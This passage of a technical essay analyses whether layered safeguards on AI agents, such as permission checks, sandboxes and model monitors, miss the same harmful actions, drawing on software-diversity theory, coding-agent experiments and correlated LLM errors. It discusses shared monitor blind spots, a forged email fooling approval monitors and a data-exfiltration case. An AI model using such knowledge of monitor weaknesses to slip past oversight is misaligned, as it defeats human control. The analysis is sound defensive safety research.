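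Majority voting is a poor model for most agent safeguards, because one layer can usually block an action without the others' agreement. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) analyses a closer equivalent, a reactor protection system in which either of two programs can order a shutdown. In the example above, a vote among three versions still fails on 5.0% of inputs, barely better than the 5.9% for one version. If either of two versions can act alone, the pair fails on only 2.5% of inputs, but either one can also raise a false alarm.

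The theory describes an average over possible programs, and a particular pair can do better or worse than that average. Littlewood and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate θ(x) for a new project without commissioning many versions. The theory also assumes that programmers work independently. Two colleagues who share a misunderstanding can produce more joint failures than the difficulty of the inputs alone would.

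### Using different methods

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both versions come from the same population, so the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if a manager makes the two teams use different methods, such as different languages or testing procedures. Each method then has its own difficulty, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), and the variance becomes a covariance:

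P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A)(mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

If the numbers stay the same as before but each method has its own 10% of hard inputs, with no overlap, each version still fails on 5.9% of inputs.

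| Hard inputs | Both versions fail |
|---|---|
| The same 10% for both methods | 2.51% |
| Independent failures, for comparison | 0.35% |
| A different 10% for each method | 0.11% |

Negative correlation can occur in practice. Bishop describes pairs of faults in reactor protection programs where one fault only ever turned a 0 into a 1 and the other only ever turned a 1 into a 0, so both could never be wrong on the same input. But such cases are hard to plan for. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from the student experiment and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the latter experiment "rather a contrived one" and conclude that developers have to measure dependence rather than assume it is absent.

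A different method also has to be reasonably good. Suppose method B fails on a random 60% of inputs, regardless of how difficult they are for method A. The covariance is then zero, so a version from A and a version from B fail independently, but both fail on 3.5% of inputs (60% of 5.9%). Two versions from method A would both fail on only 2.5%. A low φ is therefore a bad reason to choose a weak safeguard over a good one that is more correlated with the rest of the stack.

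### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Writing 27 versions of a program used to be expensive, but coding agents have made it cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original anti-missile specification to five agent products: Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. They requested one program from each of the 69 combinations of 23 models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). Twelve combinations failed to deliver one, and 48 delivered a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

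Twenty-seven of the 48 programs then made no mistakes on a million new inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 that independence predicts. This ratio is much lower than the students' ratio of ten, but it counts an input that defeats 18 programs the same as one that defeats two. We can work out from the published counts that 18 of the 21 imperfect programs all failed on the same 419 inputs.

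Most of the joint failures come from one geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions require the program to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is often larger than necessary. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) are nearly in line and fit inside a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0), but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit. The mistake affects so few random inputs that a program with no other fault had about a 92% chance of passing 200 tests.

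Using different agent products reduced the overlap in failures a little. Ron and colleagues calculated φ only for pairs in which both programs had failed at least once, because it is undefined otherwise. Of these, 87 of 158 pairs from different products (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same product (65%). The shared failures also occurred across all three programming languages. None of the 11 accepted programs from Codex failed, so on this task a buyer would have gained more by choosing the right product than by mixing several.

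Ron and colleagues nevertheless consider their experiment the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote in each. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed.

Much of that improvement comes from one bad program. It failed on 10,469 inputs, which is more than half of all the failures recorded for the 48 programs. Voting removed nearly all of its failures because, outside the 419, hardly any other program failed on the same inputs. Without that program, a single program fails on an average of 173 inputs and a group of three fails on about 123, so voting reduces failures by 29% instead of 66%.

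Outvoting a bad program is useful because a developer may not know in advance which one is bad. In this case, though, more testing would have been less work. The program failed on about 1% of inputs, so a thousand random tests would almost certainly have exposed it. A thousand tests would still have missed the geometry mistake about two times in three, and voting does little to correct it. Since 18 of the 48 programs fail on those 419 inputs, a random group of three contains at least two of those 18 programs 31% of the time.

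We can use the published failure counts to compare the two experiments more directly, including for pairs in which both programs must fail before harm occurs:

| Mean failures per million inputs | Student programs | Coding agents' programs |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 387 |
| Majority vote of three | 37 | 131 |
| Both programs in a pair | 13 | 57 |
| Both programs in a pair, if independent | 0.4 | 0.1 |

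The coding agents' programs failed less often individually than the students' programs did, but pairs of them failed together more often. Pairing two student programs reduced failures by a factor of 54, while pairing two agent programs reduced them by a factor of seven. This is weak evidence that agents are more alike than students, because a single geometry mistake accounts for nearly all of it and Ron and colleagues tried each combination only once. But in both experiments, multiplying the individual failure rates underestimates the joint failure rate, by a factor of about 36 for the students and about 550 for the agents.

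### From one specification to safeguard code

One counterexample is enough to show that writing programs separately does not make their failures independent, but not to predict how large the correlation will be elsewhere. The student programs were 327 to 1,004 lines long and all solved the same geometry problem, which happened to mask errors unusually well.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues ran a broader test in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). They had 12 language models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, and discarded any solution that failed three basic tests. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of the pairs of solutions failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, compared with 71.8% on edge cases such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. A majority vote among three solutions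 raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 90%, which was 43% of the improvement expected if failures were independent. When all three solutions came from the same model, the figure was 27%. Asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference.

These results make it much less likely that the anti-missile program is an exception. However, Nogueira and colleagues deliberately left out problems that were very easy or very hard for the models. Their calculation of how often programs would fail together by chance also assumes that all tests of the same type are equally difficult, so some of the correlation must come from differences in difficulty. The models are also older and mostly smaller than those that now write code for agent products. Stronger models' failure patterns were less similar to those of other models, but several solutions from one strong model still tended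 to fail on the same inputs.

The closest parallel in an agent product is two developers separately writing a check that keeps file edits inside a project folder. Both may fail to resolve symbolic links, just as many agents missed that three points can fit in a smaller circle. Having different people or models write the checks offers some protection, but not enough to justify multiplying their miss rates to estimate how often both fail.

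A permission check and a sandbox have less in common than two versions of one program, so Littlewood and Miller's formula fits them better than Eckhardt and Lee's. A command hidden inside a nested shell may be hard for the permission check to detect but make no difference to the sandbox. Engineers call the use of parts that work in different ways functional diversity, as when an aircraft measures its altitude by two physical principles. Littlewood and colleagues warn that even functional diversity does not guarantee independent failures, because the designers of both parts may find the same situations difficult. An approved address that can receive stolen data, as in the Claude Cowork case, could be one such situation.

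The size of the correlation also depends on the inputs. In the worked example with two levels of difficulty, when 10% of inputs are hard, two versions fail together seven times as often as they would if they failed independently. For the same programs, the factor is about 12 when 1% of inputs are hard and about two when half are. Tests on random radar data cannot measure how often an agent will attempt the actions that are hard for its safeguards, so developers need to test the layers on harmful actions like those their own agents are likely to take.

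## Which measurements show whether layers fail independently?

Running a set of harmful actions through every layer gives a developer a table with one row per action, one column per layer, and a 1 wherever a layer missed the action. Researchers summarize this table as a single number in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions about the same stack.

### Layers with different miss rates

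φ can reach 1 only if two layers miss exactly the same actions, which requires equal miss rates. Suppose one layer misses 10 of 1,000 harmful actions and another misses 100. They can share at most 10 misses, and that limit also caps φ. For miss rates p₁ ≤ p₂, the highest possible value is:

φ_max = √( p₁(1−p₂) / (p₂(1−p₁)) )

For these two layers φ_max is 0.30. At that value the weaker layer would stop nothing the better one lets through, even though a φ of 0.30 looks moderate.

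Dividing φ by φ_max corrects for this, and Yang reports both figures. When the correlation is positive, the normalised φ shows where the overlap falls between independence (0) and its maximum (1). In the example, independent layers would share one miss and fully overlapping layers would share ten. Layers that share four are three-ninths of the way from one to ten, so the normalised φ is 0.33, while the raw φ is only 0.10. For Anthropic's paid testers and its monitor, the correction raises φ from about 0.09 to 0.62.

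But normalising adds no evidence, and the result can be unstable when a layer rarely misses. If one layer misses eight of 560 actions and the other misses about a tenth of them, one more shared miss raises the normalised φ by 0.14. Raw φ can also be unstable. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated one correlation three times in a test where only about 15 of 100 attacks succeeded, and got 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17.

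### Equivalent layers and effective votes

Yang's main measure, multiplication-equivalent layers, starts from the joint miss rate instead of φ. If n independent layers each miss a share g of harmful actions, they all miss a share gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to the observed joint miss rate and solving for n gives:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). Two layers that each miss 10% and jointly miss 1% count as two independent layers. If they jointly miss 10%, they count as one. If they jointly miss 0.5%, they count as 2.3, because they fail together less often than independent layers would.

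The lowest possible value is 1 only when the miss rates are equal. Since the joint miss rate cannot exceed the smallest individual one, the floor is:

floor = ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g)

For the layers that miss 1% and 10%, the floor is 1.33, so a reader who didn't know about the floor might credit the second layer with a third of a layer's protection when it adds nothing. Yang therefore reports the floor beside each value, along with how far the value has risen from the floor toward the number of layers. When one layer is very weak, the floor is almost as high as the number of layers. One short blocklist missed 86% of harmful actions, so its pairs with monitors had floors of at least 1.83, and Yang could not use the measure to judge whether the blocklist failed independently of the monitors.

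A stack with a high value can still be unsafe. Two independent layers that each miss half of all harmful actions count as two, but they let a quarter of the actions through. Two layers that each miss 1% with φ = 0.43 count as only 1.18 independent layers, but they let through just 0.44%.

The effective number of votes answers a different question: how much information does a panel provide when someone averages its members' judgements? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes the formula from survey statistics. If k judges make errors with the same variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation φ̄, the variance of their mean error is σ²(1 + (k−1)φ̄)/k. An average of n independent judges would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives:

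effective votes = k / (1 + (k−1)φ̄)

As the panel size k grows, the effective number of independent votes approaches 1/φ̄. With φ̄ = 0.43, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 2.3 independent votes. Kohli's nine language models, with φ̄ = 0.39, were equivalent to about 2.2. Kohli got nearly the same answer by dividing k by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which does not require the pairs to be about equally correlated.

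| Stack | Joint miss rate | Multiplication-equivalent layers | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers miss 10% each, φ = 0 | 1% | 2 | 2 |
| Two layers miss 10% each, φ = 0.43 | 4.87% | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| Two layers miss 1% each, φ = 0.43 | 0.44% | 1.18 | 1.40 |
| Three layers miss 10% each; two are identical and the third is independent | 1% | 2 | 1.8 |

In the last row, an average counts the duplicated layer twice and gives the independent one too little weight, so the three votes are equivalent to 1.8 independent votes. In a stack where any layer can block, the duplicate does not change the joint miss rate, which is that of two independent layers.

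Effective votes are the right measure when a developer averages the scores of several monitors, but not when each layer can block an action alone, partly because the formula ignores miss rates. It also accounts only for pairs of layers, which is a serious limitation for stacks of three or more.

### Pairs do not determine the all-fail rate

Suppose each of three layers misses 100 of 1,000 harmful actions, and each pair of layers shares 20 misses. Every pair then has φ = 0.11, and the effective number of votes is 2.45. These figures are compatible with two very different stacks:

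| Harmful actions missed by | Stack A | Stack B |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | 760 | 740 |
| Exactly one layer | 180 | 240 |
| Exactly two layers | 60 | 0 |
| All three layers | 0 | 20 |

In stack A, each pair of layers shares a different set of 20 misses, all of which the third layer catches. In stack B, every pair shares the same 20 misses, so 20 actions get past all three layers, compared with one if the layers were independent. Stack B therefore counts as 1.7 multiplication-equivalent layers. Stack A has no joint misses, so the formula gives no value.

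Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general result that, for three or more models, the individual error rates and all the pairwise correlations together do not determine the all-fail rate. The mathematics is old, as Chen acknowledges, and comparing stacks A and B shows why it works. Stack B has 20 more actions than stack A in the group that all three layers miss, and 20 more in each of the three groups that only one layer misses. It has 20 fewer in each of the three groups that exactly two layers miss, and 20 fewer in the group that no layer misses. The first two layers share the same number of misses in both stacks, because in stack B the third layer also misses 20 more of them and catches 20 fewer. The same is true of every other pair, and each layer's total number of misses is also unchanged.

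Even if failures are uncorrelated within every pair of layers, the layers may not fail independently as a group. In Chen's example, each of three models fails half the time and each pair fails together a quarter of the time, as independent models would. Yet all three could fail together a quarter of the time or never, whereas three independent models would fail together an eighth of the time.

Chen also describes a mechanism that pairwise figures tend to understate. Suppose a share π of questions defeats every model, and on the rest each model fails independently with probability a. All m models then fail with probability:

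π + (1−π)aᵐ

With π = 2% and a = 8.2%, each model fails 10% of the time. Two models fail together 2.7% of the time, three fail together 2.05% of the time, and ten fail together 2.00% of the time. Adding models cannot reduce this rate below 2%, just as adding channels cannot reduce it below βp in the beta factor model.

Chen compared this with a smoother model, in which each language model has a hidden score and fails when the score is too low. The scores are correlated just enough to reproduce how often pairs fail together. As the number of language models grows, the predicted rate at which all of them fail falls towards zero in the smoother model but not in the first. In a test on mathematics problems, all 67 language models failed on 5.2% of the questions, about 2.5 times the smoother model's prediction.

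Chen attributes the excess to a shared cause, or "shock", that affects every model at once. The data fit that explanation, although they include only 17 questions that every model got wrong. But the shock can be a question that is too hard for all the models or an error in the answer key, so the excess does not show that the models share a flaw. In a separate programming test, Chen guarded against answer-key errors by keeping only problems with a known solution that the grader accepted. Tests of safeguards need a similar check, because if someone wrongly labels a harmless action as harmful, every layer that correctly allows it appears to have failed.

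The size of the excess also depends on which correlation is used to fit the smooth model. The correct one is the correlation between the hidden scores (the tetrachoric correlation), which was 0.78 in the mathematics test. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used the ordinary φ of 0.53 instead and put the excess at 32 times the prediction.

A single figure can also hide which layers fail together. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) cites a theory from distributed computing that specifies which sets of participants can fail together, instead of how many. In the paper's example, three strong models all read the same invoice email before approving a payment, so they amount to "one monitor counted three times". A monitor that checks the company's own supplier records is not part of that set, because a forged email does not change those records.

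### How many harmful actions a test needs

Counting joint misses measures a stack's all-fail rate directly, but good stacks have few joint misses. In one of Yang's three collections, no pair of a rule layer and a monitor missed the same action across 129 harmful actions. If a pair's true joint miss rate is r, the chance of seeing no joint misses in n actions is (1−r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n (the "rule of three"). For 129 actions, the 95% upper limit on r is therefore 2.3%.

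*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the same calculation for drug trials and warns that zero observed events do not show that a drug is harmless. Zero joint misses is likewise weak evidence that safeguards fail independently. Two independent layers that each miss 10% of actions would have no joint misses in 129 actions about 27% of the time. Two layers with the same individual miss rates but a joint miss rate of 2%, twice the 1% expected under independence, would have none about 7% of the time.

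Better layers need much larger tests. If two layers each miss 1% of harmful actions, independence implies a joint miss rate of 0.01%. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 30,000 harmful actions with no joint misses, or about 47,000 with one. At these miss rates, a φ of 0.01 doubles the joint miss rate, but in a test of 10,000 harmful actions it raises the expected number of joint misses only from one to two.

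The 30,000 actions must also be separate random draws from the harmful actions the agent might take. Rewording a few hundred attacks many times could produce 30,000 actions, but it would not provide the evidence needed.

When aircraft makers began to rely on redundant software, NASA researchers found that testing it long enough to confirm the required reliability was infeasible. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered systems whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than about one in a billion. Testing one such system until its first failure would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

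The failure rates of individual components don't determine how often a redundant system fails. Suppose three versions of a program each fail on one input in a million, run once a second and take a majority vote. If they fail independently, an engineer could measure the individual rates in a reasonable time and calculate that the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, the same individual rates are compatible with any hourly failure probability from zero to about one in a hundred. The engineer then has to measure directly how often versions fail together, because that rate appears in the formula on its own, not multiplied by another small number. Measuring it takes about as much testing as measuring the failure rate of the whole system.

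Butler and Finelli also show that a long test can miss correlated failures. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours, about a thousand times as often as independence predicts. A test lasting 100 years would probably record no joint failure. They conclude that experiments can refute independence when joint failures are frequent enough to observe, as Knight and Leveson's did, but can never confirm it for systems that need extreme reliability.

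The argument also applies to agents on a smaller scale, although their developers can run tests far faster than aircraft engineers could in 1991 and few promise one failure in a billion. A few hundred harmful actions are enough to roughly estimate the miss rates of two layers that each miss 1%. Multiplying those rates gives a combined miss rate of 0.01% without further testing. Supporting that figure without assuming independence takes about a hundred times as many actions.

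### Separating difficulty from other causes

When a test finds a correlation, researchers can estimate how much of it arises because some actions are hard for any layer to recognise. They group the cases by difficulty and calculate how many joint misses independent layers would have within each group. If difficulty explains the whole correlation, these expected misses should add up to the observed number.

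In the earlier example of two versions, 90% of inputs are easy and 10% are hard. Over 10,000 cases, multiplying the overall miss rates predicts 35 joint misses, and multiplying the rates separately for easy and hard cases predicts 251. If 350 actually occur, that is 315 more than simple independence predicts, and difficulty explains 216 of them (251 − 35), or 69%.

Nobody knows how difficult each case is, so Yang estimates difficulty by the share of layers that miss the case, leaving out the two layers being compared. Including them would be circular, because a case that both missed would count as hard for that reason alone.

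The result then depends on which other layers are used to score difficulty. When Yang used the two remaining monitors, difficulty explained 62% of the excess joint misses between monitors. Adding the rule layer to the score lowered that share to 48% for the same pairs. When an escalation to a human counted as a catch instead of a miss, the shares were 54% without the rule layer and 32% with it. Including the rule layer makes the score less accurate because it misses commands that match none of its patterns, and those misses are a poor guide to which commands are hard for a monitor.

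A less accurate difficulty score can lower the share of the excess that difficulty appears to explain. If the score in the worked example put half of the hard cases in the easy group, that share would fall from 69% to 32%, even though the layers had not changed.

The error can also go the other way. If similar training gives all the monitors the same blind spot, the monitors used for scoring will miss those cases too, and those cases will be scored as difficult. A high share explained by difficulty is therefore poor evidence that the monitors have no flaw in common.

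Other ways of scoring difficulty have different weaknesses. Kohli scored items by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about them. Dividing the items into three groups by this score explained 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, and using ten groups explained 13.5%. These low shares are unsurprising, since what people find ambiguous may differ from what models find hard. Alotaibi and Ahmed scored each harmful request by how often an attack succeeded against a model without safeguards, which explained 71% of the correlation between most of their safeguards. A statistical model that estimated a hidden difficulty for each request explained 83%. On a second target model that refused more readily, the attack-success score explained only 34%.

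As another control, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack several times with no safeguard in place, and the successes of different runs had an average correlation of 0.62. A similar correlation between two safeguards may therefore come from the attack and the requests, and none of their 21 safeguard pairs clearly exceeded it. In a related test, two safeguards blocked none of 800 prompts and had a φ of 1. Both had passed on the model's own answers, some harmful and some not, so their results were identical. Without the results for the unprotected model, the two safeguards would have seemed to share a weakness.

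### "No correlation detected" and "independence shown"

A standard significance test assumes independence and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. With a small sample, the test can easily miss a real correlation. To show independence, researchers need an equivalence test, in which they decide beforehand how much correlation is too small to matter and then test whether the true value lies within that limit.

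Yang tested whether layers fail independently in four pairs, each combining the rule layer with a monitor. The test used the odds ratio, which is the odds that one layer misses when the other has missed, divided by the odds that it misses when the other has not. A ratio of 1 means independence, and to pass, a pair's plausible range had to lie between 0.5 and 2. None of the pairs passed, but three had samples so small that they would have failed even with an observed odds ratio of exactly 1.

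All four pairs passed under a looser limit, φ below 0.30, but so did two monitors that plainly do not fail independently, with an odds ratio of 8.5. Yang had included monitor pairs to check for this kind of false pass, and rejected the limit. Yang concluded that the data showed no detectable correlation between the rules and the monitors but did not establish independence.

Even if the layers had passed the stricter test, they could still have failed together more often than independent layers would. If two layers each miss 10%, an odds ratio of 2 gives a joint miss rate of 1.7%, compared with 1% for independent layers.

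Developers can often avoid the question of independence by reporting an upper limit on the joint miss rate. For example, if five of 1,000 harmful test actions get past every layer, the true rate is probably below about 1.05%. That limit holds whether or not the layers fail independently, provided the test actions resemble the ones the agent will attempt.

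## How often do different language models make the same mistakes?

A developer who wants a second model monitor can buy one from a different company, hoping it will make different mistakes. Public test questions are the easiest way to check whether models from different companies make different mistakes, because hundreds of models have answered the same questions.

### Agreement on wrong answers

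*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard provided 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm provided 71 models' answers to 14,042. For each pair of models, the study counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

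This chance rate is too low, because it assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. Suppose 70% of the models that err choose one wrong option, 20% choose another, and 10% choose the third. Two unconnected models that both err will then agree 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). An agreement rate of 60% is therefore only weak evidence that the models learned the same mistake.

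Kim and colleagues also estimated what raises the agreement rate:

| Property of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

On Helm, accuracy matters far more than the developer in how often models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues suggest that models converge on the same errors as they improve, and note that Goel and colleagues found the same pattern with a different measure. A more mundane explanation is that better models no longer make the easy mistakes, so the questions they still get wrong are more likely to have one very tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key.

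Different companies may offer the same model under different names. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

The 60% figure is also of limited use to a developer stacking safeguards. A monitor either stops a harmful action or misses it, so when two monitors both err on a harmful action, they always make the same mistake. The developer needs to know how often both err, which the agreement rate doesn't measure.

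### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen measured how often 67 language models from 21 developers all failed on the same problem. The models ranged from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro down to small models that anyone can download. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model that Chen fitted to the correlation between every pair of language models predicted only 2.3%, or about eight problems. Because the result rests on only 17 problems, the 95% interval for the all-fail rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. The prediction falls below that interval, so the excess is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

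Chen's other tests gave very different rates:

| Test | Models | Questions | All models failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 5.2% |
| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 298 | 4.4% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 7.9% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0% |
| Graduate-level science, written answers | 18 | 79 | 12.7% |

The last two rows use the same science questions. Chen removed the answer options from 79 of them, and every model then failed ten of those. Luck is surely part of the reason. If 18 models guess among four options, the chance that all of them guess wrong is only 0.6%. Written answers are harder to guess, and also harder to grade. Chen graded them by a majority vote of five models. The share of questions that every model failed would be 3.8% if one grader's approval were enough to pass an answer, and 24% if all five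 had to approve.

A monitor is much less likely to catch a harmful action by luck than a model is to guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question, even though the monitor has only two options. If it fails to recognise a harmful action, it will block it only about as often as it blocks harmless ones, which for Claude Code's monitor was 0.4% of ordinary traffic. In this respect, the written answers are a better comparison for monitors than the multiple-choice ones.

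Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the answer key. These nine models are the panel that was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. On 29 of the 51, all nine gave the same wrong answer. When all nine models agreed on an answer, they were wrong 9% of the time.

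The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or making the models' answers more random left the panel at about 2.2 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered that number to 1.9.

Kohli estimates that people did better than the models, with ten annotators worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on three sets of items. But the comparison favours people because the right answer was whatever most of them chose, so they could not all be wrong at once, as the models could.

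### Same family, different families

Models from different families fail together only slightly less often than models from the same family, which suggests that shared training within a company doesn't cause most of the overlap.

Chen calculated the correlations (φ) between the errors of 15 models from nine developers. On a mixture of mostly easy question sets, φ averaged 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On a harder set, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. Kohli's panel had only two same-family pairs, both with a φ of about 0.44, while the cross-family average was 0.39. The three most correlated pairs in the panel each combined models from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4o (0.59), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.56). When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the average correlation rose to about 0.44,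 because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a case closer to two monitors checking one action. They gave true and false claims to 15 open models from five families and counted how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim, the counterpart of two monitors allowing the same harmful action. They took each model's verdict both from its yes-or-no answer and from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

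With one type of probe, φ was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% in same-family pairs and 8.9% in cross-family pairs. With another type of probe, φ was also lower across families, but joint acceptance was higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% within families. This was partly because two of the families had only one model each. Those models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, joint acceptance with the second probe was 8.4% for both kinds of pair.

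The correlations from all three sources can be put on one scale by asking how often two monitors would both miss if each missed 10% of harmful actions:

| Measurement | φ, same family | φ, different families | Both miss, same family | Both miss, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 | 4.9% | 4.5% |
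| Gorbett and colleagues, first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second probe | 0.42 | 0.35 | 4.8% | 4.2% |

If the monitors failed independently, both would miss 1%. Using monitors from different model families closes at most about a quarter of the gap between the same-family figure and 1%, and about a twentieth in Chen's harder test.

Errors are much more correlated between two runs of one model than between two different models. Chen found a φ of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model, and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar drop on rough numerical estimates, from 0.91 for one model to 0.59 for different models, and found no detectable effect of model family. A developer gains more by replacing a second copy of a monitor with a different model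 than by requiring that model to come from another company.

Gorbett and colleagues argue that accuracy matters more than model family. They split the rate at which both models accept a false claim into the product of their individual error rates and a term due to correlation. Using the first type of probe instead of the models' answers reduced joint acceptance from 13.3% to 9.1%. Most of the drop came from the product, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

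That conclusion depends on how often the models err. These models accepted roughly a fifth of false claims, so the product of their error rates was large. For better monitors, the correlation term makes up nearly all of the joint miss rate. Lowering φ from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut joint misses by 21% if each monitor missed 10% of harmful actions, and by 27% if each missed 1%. Choosing the second monitor from a different model family is then worthwhile, but the two monitors' misses would still be far from independent.

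### Predicting which models will fail together

Model family is a poor criterion for choosing a pair of models. In the comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs. Researchers looked for better criteria in two lines of work from autumn 2026.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared failures from ordinary text. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how well two models' responses compress together. If C(x) is the compressed length of response x, and C(xy) is the compressed length of x followed by y, the distance between them is:

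distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Suppose two responses each compress to 1,000 bytes. If they compress to 1,100 bytes together, the second adds little to the first, and the distance is 0.1. If they compress to 1,700 bytes together, the distance is 0.7. Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation after shuffling the bytes within each response, then removed the part of the original distance that they could predict from the shuffled responses. The remainder reflects how the models arrange their text, rather than its length or which characters it uses.

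Tieman and Markou then tested the same models on ten unrelated sets of questions. Pairs with a greater distance gave the same wrong answer less often, even after controlling for the models' accuracy and how similar their responses were in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten sets but weak, averaging −0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. It weakened to between −0.11 and −0.13 when they used better measures of meaning, although versions of the distance that removed each model's general tendencies did better.

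The practical gain was also modest. Under a majority vote, panels of five models chosen for this kind of diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels. All five models were wrong on 0.39 fewer questions per 100, which is the more relevant result for safeguards that can each block an action alone. The method needs no answer key and no access to a model's internals, so it could help a developer shortlist monitors, but it can't replace testing them on harmful actions.

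Gorbett and colleagues looked for individual errors that models share, rather than for promising pairs of models. One of their methods, which needs no answer key, asks each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models both accept both claims, they must share at least one error. On three harder datasets, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. It misses shared errors when both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

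They also trained a classifier on both models' internal activity to pick out the false claims among those both had accepted. Given one false claim and one true claim from a familiar dataset, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time. On new datasets, that fell to between 64% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Using both models' activity worked no better than using the better model's alone. A probe trained to tell true claims from false ones did better than the classifier, at 90% on familiar data. The shared errors had no distinctive pattern in the models' activity, and the best way to find them was to use a more accurate probe.

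### Why the mistakes overlap

The simplest explanation for shared mistakes, as with separately written programs, is that some questions are hard for every model. Gorbett and colleagues think shared errors probably concentrate on such claims, including popular misconceptions, which would explain why switching to a different model family barely helps. Ambiguity to human readers can't be the only cause, because Kohli found that the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes on 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed on the answer.

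Shared training data could make different models learn the same mistake. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reports that in 8% of the wrong answers from 18 models, the model solved the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle after the test had changed its key condition. Models trained on the same riddle could easily make the same mistake. Similarly, a monitor might pass a dangerous command because it closely resembles a harmless one that is common on the web.

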